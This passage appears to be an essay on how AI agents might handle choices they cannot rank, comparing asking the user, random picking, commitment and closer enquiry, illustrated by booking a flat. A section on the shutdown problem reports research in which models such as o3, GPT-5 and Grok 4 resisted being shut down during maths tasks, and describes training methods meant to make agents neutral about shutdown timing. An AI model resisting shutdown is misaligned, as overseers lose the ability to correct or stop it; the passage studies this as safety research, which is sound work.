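Wang's most philosophical criticism is that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, although no current AI responds to reasons. A self-driving car may always avoid a route with a 50 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, but not because it understands why killing is wrong. The criticism matters if the machine itself is supposed to face hard choices, but much less if it only has to flag choices that are hard for the people it serves, because it can sort cases correctly without responding to the reasons behind them.

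Chang told Cherwell that AI models need a "fundamental rewiring of their architecture". A smaller change may be enough for systems with explicit scores, because Wang's panel only adds more scorers and a rule for combining them. The panel also works whether parity, vagueness or incomparability explains hard choices. The two proposals are compatible, because a hiring system that flags candidates who are on a par must first detect them, and a panel of scorers could do that.

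## Should an agent that cannot rank its options ask, pick or commit?

Wang lists three policies for an agent that can't rank flats A and B for the woman. The agent can ask her to choose, pick a flat arbitrarily, or resolve the choice itself by coming to favour one flat, which is the machine's version of commitment. Wang doesn't recommend one policy for every case. The best policy depends on how much is at stake, whether she can undo the choice and whether the agent can reach her.

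### Asking the user

The main argument for asking is that the choice belongs to the user. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make more and more choices for people, as banks' algorithms already do when they decide who gets a mortgage. People can keep some control over such systems by, for example, aborting a machine's decision or setting the weights it uses. Chang wants machines to also bring in a person whenever they face a hard choice.

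Chang's objection to settling hard choices with a coin applies to machines too. A toss is always permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never when the options are on a par. So whether an agent may toss a coin depends on which explanation of hard choices is correct, and philosophers haven't settled that.

The rule is also limited to what is "intrinsically" permissible, meaning permissible because of how the options compare. Chang counts saving time as an "extrinsic" basis for choosing, so the rule seems not to forbid a coin toss when the offers on both flats expire in five minutes.

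In the interview with Cherwell, Chang adds that a machine can't commit on a person's behalf, however sophisticated it is. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, draws a similar conclusion. Kozlovski thinks whether to delegate a choice depends on whether it has a right answer, not simply on how important it is, since people already let AI trade stocks and drive cars. When there is a right answer, people are like detectives, and an AI may be a better detective. In a hard choice they are more like authors, and someone who delegates it gives up some of her power to shape who she is.

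This argument is persuasive about a choice between music and accountancy, but it doesn't extend to every choice between options that are hard to rank, because the stakes do seem to matter. Two desserts can be just as hard to rank, yet few people would feel diminished if an app chose for them. Driving is also a poor example of a task that has right answers, because it involves constant trade-offs between safety and speed, and between one person's risk and another's.

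### Too many questions

Handing every hard choice back to the user would often defeat the purpose of having an agent. Wang points out that a self-driving car could face many hard choices on one journey, and passing them all to the driver would be a serious safety hazard. The same is probably true of algorithmic trading and some medical and military systems.

Booking a flat is less urgent, but an agent that asked about every pair it couldn't rank would still ask more questions than users would tolerate. A search that returns 40 flats gives 780 pairs to compare. If the agent permits weights on cheapness from 0.4 to 0.6 and the scores are evenly spread, it will be unable to rank about 13 per cent of the pairs, or roughly 100. A better agent would first discard every flat that another flat beats at all the permitted weights, then ask the user one question about how much cheapness matters.

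Organ allocation shows how a single answer can settle many choices. In one liver allocation policy that Wang describes, a fixed rule would rank patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. The size of the penalty is a value judgement, because sharing organs more widely gives patients in different regions a more equal chance but also increases transport time and the risk to the organ. Policymakers would only have to make that judgement once, rather than each time a liver arrives.

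Asking in advance also has a drawback, because most people find it easier to choose between two actual flats than to say what weight they put on cheapness. The woman may answer 0.5 only because it sounds balanced. The agent could instead show her two or three of the flats it can't rank and work out a weight from her choice. If she is going to share the flat, the agent also has to decide whom to ask.

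### When the question steers the answer

An agent that hands back a choice also decides how to present it. The Behavioural Insights Team tested how AI advice affects people who face a decoy. In the trial for its paper *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States imagined subscribing to a magazine. For the Americans, online access cost $59, and print and online access together cost $125. Half of the participants also saw a decoy, which was print alone for the same $125.

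One group had no AI help. A second could click to consult an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it a message before answering. A fourth had to consult a version that asked questions to make people reflect and gave no answers. The table shows the share of each group that chose the cheap subscription, calculated from BIT's regression estimates.

| Group | No decoy | With decoy | Fall in percentage points |
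|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 68% | 10 |
| Optional assistant | 83% | 65% | 18 |
| Compulsory assistant | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| Compulsory reflective assistant | 81% | 64% | 17 |

Without AI, the decoy reduced the share of people choosing the cheap subscription but did not increase the share choosing the full one, so the difference must have gone to the decoy. Requiring people to use the assistant tripled the decoy's effect on the cheap subscription. BIT found a possible explanation in its user testing. When there was no decoy, the assistant could treat the more expensive full subscription as a pricing trick and push people towards the cheap one. With the decoy present, it correctly warned that the decoy would push people towards the full subscription, but then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice.

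The size of the effect is uncertain because 94 per cent of the people without AI finished the survey, compared with 70 per cent of those who had to consult the ordinary assistant. BIT calculates that in the worst case these dropouts could greatly reduce the effect or even reverse it.

The same assistant helped in another part of the trial. People imagined having already paid for a hotel meeting room when a library offered a better one free. Without AI, they were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel if they had paid $300 than if they had paid a $30 deposit. With the compulsory assistant, the difference fell to 16 points. Advice may have helped with the meeting-room question but not the magazine question because the first has a right answer and the second depends on the reader's tastes.

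An agent that asks the woman to choose between flats A and B should therefore leave out flat D, which A dominates. It should also vary which flat it lists first, and say that A is cheaper and B is better located. If it recommends one, its reason should not depend on D being an option.

### Picking at random

Picking is quick and doesn't interrupt anyone. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot facing a hard choice might treat all the options as good enough and toss a coin. They think this idea deserves a closer look, but stress that the robot must first be able to tell which choices are hard.

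An agent that picks between options it cannot rank should use a random number generator. A line of ordinary code can make a fair draw, whereas a language model choosing by itself is likely to favour an option because of where it appears in the list. The agent should also draw only once and remember which options it rejected, so that nobody can lead it through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off.

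A fair draw matters more when many people rely on the same model. Suppose ten landlords each have to choose between the same two applicants, one with a higher income and the other with better references, and their agents can't rank the two applicants. If all ten agents run on one model that arbitrarily favours income in such cases, the second applicant loses every time. If each agent tosses its own coin, she has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all ten. The draws are fair only if the agents were right not to rank the applicants.

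Wang worries that a random draw breaks the causal link between an agent's internal state and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from responsibility for what it does. This counts against picking in hard cases if AI agents should answer for some of their choices. Wang admits that this is a big assumption, since most philosophers seem sceptical of it.

A recorded draw may improve accountability for the people who build and run the agent. A company can log which flats the agent considered, why it couldn't rank them and how the draw came out. The woman could then check each step much more easily than she could check the reasons a language model generates for a choice it made out of habit.

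### Random choice and the off switch

Elliott Thornley, who defends the rule of looking back at rejected options, has also proposed that designers deliberately build gaps into agents' own preferences, and use random choice, to stop the agents from resisting shutdown.

An agent can usually get more of its job done if it keeps running, so it may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. If designers make it prefer shutdown, it has a reason to get itself switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains and criticises a theorem Thornley proved about this problem. In the theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone will press it. Given six assumptions about how the agent chooses, it will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed, and will reliably press the button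 if it prefers what happens when it is.

Thornley's solution in *The Shutdown Problem* is to train agents to have no preference between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times. Thornley (2025) calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. A trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown. For example, an agent that collects coins can prefer two coins to one when shutdown comes at the same time in both cases, but not when it comes at different times.

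The small-improvement test shows why the agent needs a gap here rather than indifference. If it were indifferent between one coin with an early shutdown and one coin with a late shutdown, it would prefer two coins with a late shutdown to one coin with an early shutdown, and so have a reason to delay shutdown. It also could not be indifferent between every early and every late outcome, because one coin early would then be as good as either one or two coins late. By transitivity, one coin late would be as good as two, which contradicts its preference for more coins.

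Designers train this gap in an agent's preferences by giving the agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tried this with simple agents in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves from square to square. Some squares hold coins, and stepping on a button delays shutdown, which makes the trajectory longer. With this reward, the agent does best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can at each length.

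They scored each agent in two ways. "Neutrality" measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability of a trajectory of length l. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. "Usefulness" measures the share of the obtainable coins that the agent collects at each length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The trained agents learned to be both neutral and useful.

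In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to more complex agents and to language models. They also tested the language models in a setting unlike their training, where a model could give something up to influence when shutdown would happen. The table gives their results.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice, before and after |
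|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

This is a large improvement, but Qwen would still pay almost a third of the time. An agent with no preference about when it shuts down would have no reason to pay.

Thorstad objects that the method makes agents less useful in the ordinary sense. Suppose an agent can either collect one coin or press a button to gain time and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets a perfect Usefulness score because the score only measures how well an agent does in the time it ends up with. The loss grows without limit as the longer trajectory gets more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

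How much this matters depends on what the button represents. If pressing it means overriding an operator who wants the agent off, the training is meant to make the agent give up the extra coins. If the operator would happily allow more time, losing the coins is a real drawback, and the operator needs a way to grant the time so that the agent doesn't leave it to chance.

Thorstad also doubts that the danger is great enough to justify the drawbacks. In Thornley's theorem, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. If someone did ask, the agent would learn that carrying on may do harm, and if it cares about people's wishes, it might comply even though it would otherwise prefer to continue. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to.

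Experiments on older models give this reply some support. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which models learned partway through a list of maths problems that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 for Grok 4. In a later test by a team at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions stopped three leading models from resisting at all. Most of these models evidently responded to requests, but Thornley's method is meant for agents that might not. A maths exercise also reveals little about how an agent would behave when more is at stake.

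Benavoli and colleagues take a different approach to shutdown. They extend their assistance game so that each instruction has separate parts for the task and for whether to shut down, and they require the user's preferences about the task to be independent of her preferences about shutdown. The agent then doesn't need a gap in its own preferences about when it stops, but the approach works only if the agent actually adopts the user's preferences.

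An agent that books flats should toss a coin once and stick to the result, but Thornley's agents, which are trained to be neutral between shutdown times, have to keep randomising. A settled habit would amount to preferring one shutdown time to another.

### Can an agent commit?

Commitment would let an agent avoid both interrupting the user and leaving the choice of her home to chance. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation that changes the chooser. Sartre's student would have changed himself by deciding to join the Free French, but not by tossing a coin. An agent that switches to a single set of weights or draws lots doesn't resolve a choice in this sense.

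Wang argues that current agents can't commit, and calls this the Resolution Problem. People can reconsider their aims and reorder their priorities, but no known technology lets an agent change its objectives in a similar way. Some systems adjust their own reward models, but people design the procedure and decide its purpose. Wang treats this as a fact about present technology and admits that it would be hard to prove. Upbringing and circumstance also shape how people revise their aims, so the contrast isn't absolute, but people don't usually revise them to serve a designer's purposes.

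Laitinen and Sahlgren think that robots lack something more basic, which is a will and an authority over their own lives that others should respect. A person can bind herself by a promise because she has both. A robot may end up taking flat A, but that gives nobody a reason to prefer A.

They also doubt that designers can commit on a robot's behalf. A robot programmed always to choose A over B no longer recognises that choice as hard. New hard choices will appear, such as one between A and a slightly improved B. The designer may also be the wrong person to decide. Nobody can make a committee's decision before the committee meets, and the designer of a voting machine has power over an election but not the voters' authority.

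The point about authority is the strongest. The point about new hard choices applies to committing to flat A over flat B, but not to committing to a weight. If the agent gives cheapness a fixed weight of 0.6, A still beats the slightly improved B, and the woman can set that weight herself. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that users can't foresee every hard choice when they choose their settings, which is true if she starts to care about something new, such as noise. But she can decide in advance how to weigh price and location, without directing the agent in real time.

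Giving agents the power to revise their own objectives would be riskier. Suppose the agent may raise or lower its weight on cheapness by 0.1 whenever it meets a hard choice. If the weight starts at 0.5 and the agent commits to cheapness four times, the weight rises to 0.9. The agent would then choose a flat that scores 9 for cheapness and 0 for location over flat A, because the overall scores would be 8.1 and 7.7. Each change was small, but together they lead the agent to make choices that she would reject at any weight she considers reasonable.

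A limit that the agent can't change would prevent this. If its weight had to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the flat with the terrible location would never beat A. Wang notes that resolving hard choices requires only this kind of bounded change, not full autonomy, but warns that the line between the two may be thin. Changing objectives would also make an agent's decisions harder to explain, and people may want to make some value trade-offs themselves even if machines could.

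However, Wang sees some reason to develop agents that can commit, if there are cases where neither asking nor picking at random is suitable, but does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The case for commitment is weak for booking flats, because the agent can be just as consistent by using a weight the woman has approved, without deciding what she should care about.

### Looking more closely first

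Sometimes the agent can avoid all three policies by describing the options in more detail. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give the example of an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. The two seem to be in conflict until they work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

London and Mohseni model this as splitting one option into two more specific versions. Suppose the versions turn out to be worth u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability that the original option would have led to the first. Before learning what the versions are worth, a rational agent should value the original option at the expected value of the average q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂. The better version is never worth less than this average, and it is worth more whenever u₁ and u₂ differ. An agent that can choose between the versions can therefore expect to gain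 by telling them apart.

This can also remove the need for a hard choice. Suppose the listing for flat A covers two flats on the same estate, and its scores of 8 for cheapness and 5 for location are averages. The agent asks the woman what she means by a good location, and she says she wants to be near the station. It finds that one of the two flats is next to the station and scores 8.5 on both criteria, while the other scores 7.5 for cheapness and 1.5 for location. The first is better than flat B (5 and 8) on both, so she no longer has to decide how much cheapness matters.

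She is unlikely to find such a flat. London and Mohseni prove that if an agent's beliefs allow for an option that is best in every respect, looking closer has some chance of revealing one, but that chance may be tiny. If one of the two flats scored 8.2 and 5.4 and the other 7.8 and 4.6, the first would be better on both counts but still hard to rank against B.

If each round of enquiry loses the agent the same number of points and the expected gains keep shrinking, the agent should start, and continue, only while the next round's expected gain is at least as large as the loss. For example, if each round loses 0.1 points and the expected gains are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, the agent should stop after two rounds.

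This is a useful middle course because the agent learns what the user already cares about without having to adopt new aims. It works only if the enquiry is open-minded. London and Mohseni assume that the agent doesn't expect its view of an option to become more favourable or less favourable, and an agent that asked only about the advantages of flat A would break that assumption.

### Booking the flat

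Suppose the agent has looked closely enough and still can't rank A and B. It doesn't know whether the woman has a gap in her preferences or just hasn't told it her weight. Say there is an even chance that she has a definite weight and that, if she does, it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. A random pick will then be wrong half the time, and the wrong flat will be 0.6 points worse. If a point is worth £10 a night to her, picking at random costs her £1.50 on average for a one-night stay and almost £550 for a year. A question that takes her a minute to answer is hardly worth asking for one night but obviously worth asking for a year.

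If she does have a gap, asking lets her make the choice herself, but it won't get her a better flat by her own standards. Making the choice herself probably matters more to her for a home than for a night away. The table lists a reasonable policy for each case.

| Booking | The agent can reach her | The agent can't reach her |
|---|---|---|
| One night, free cancellation | Pick and tell her | Pick and leave her a message |
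| One night, no refund | Pick, unless she likes to decide such things | Pick |
| A year's lease, with a week to withdraw | Ask before signing | Sign for one if both may go, and ask her within the week |
| A year's lease, binding at once | Ask and wait for her answer | Don't sign unless she has authorised it |

A right to cancel makes picking safer, but once the agent has signed for flat A, the user may keep it only because withdrawing takes effort. The agent should therefore tell her that it chose at random, that B was just as reasonable, and how she can switch while B is still available.

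The binding lease is the hardest case when the agent can't reach her. If she has somewhere to live, losing both flats is usually better than committing her to a year in a home she hasn't agreed to. But if her current lease ends tomorrow and both flats are far better than having nowhere to go, refusing to pick would be a serious mistake. She can avoid this dilemma by telling the agent beforehand what rent it may accept, how long it should keep trying to reach her and whether it may then toss a coin.
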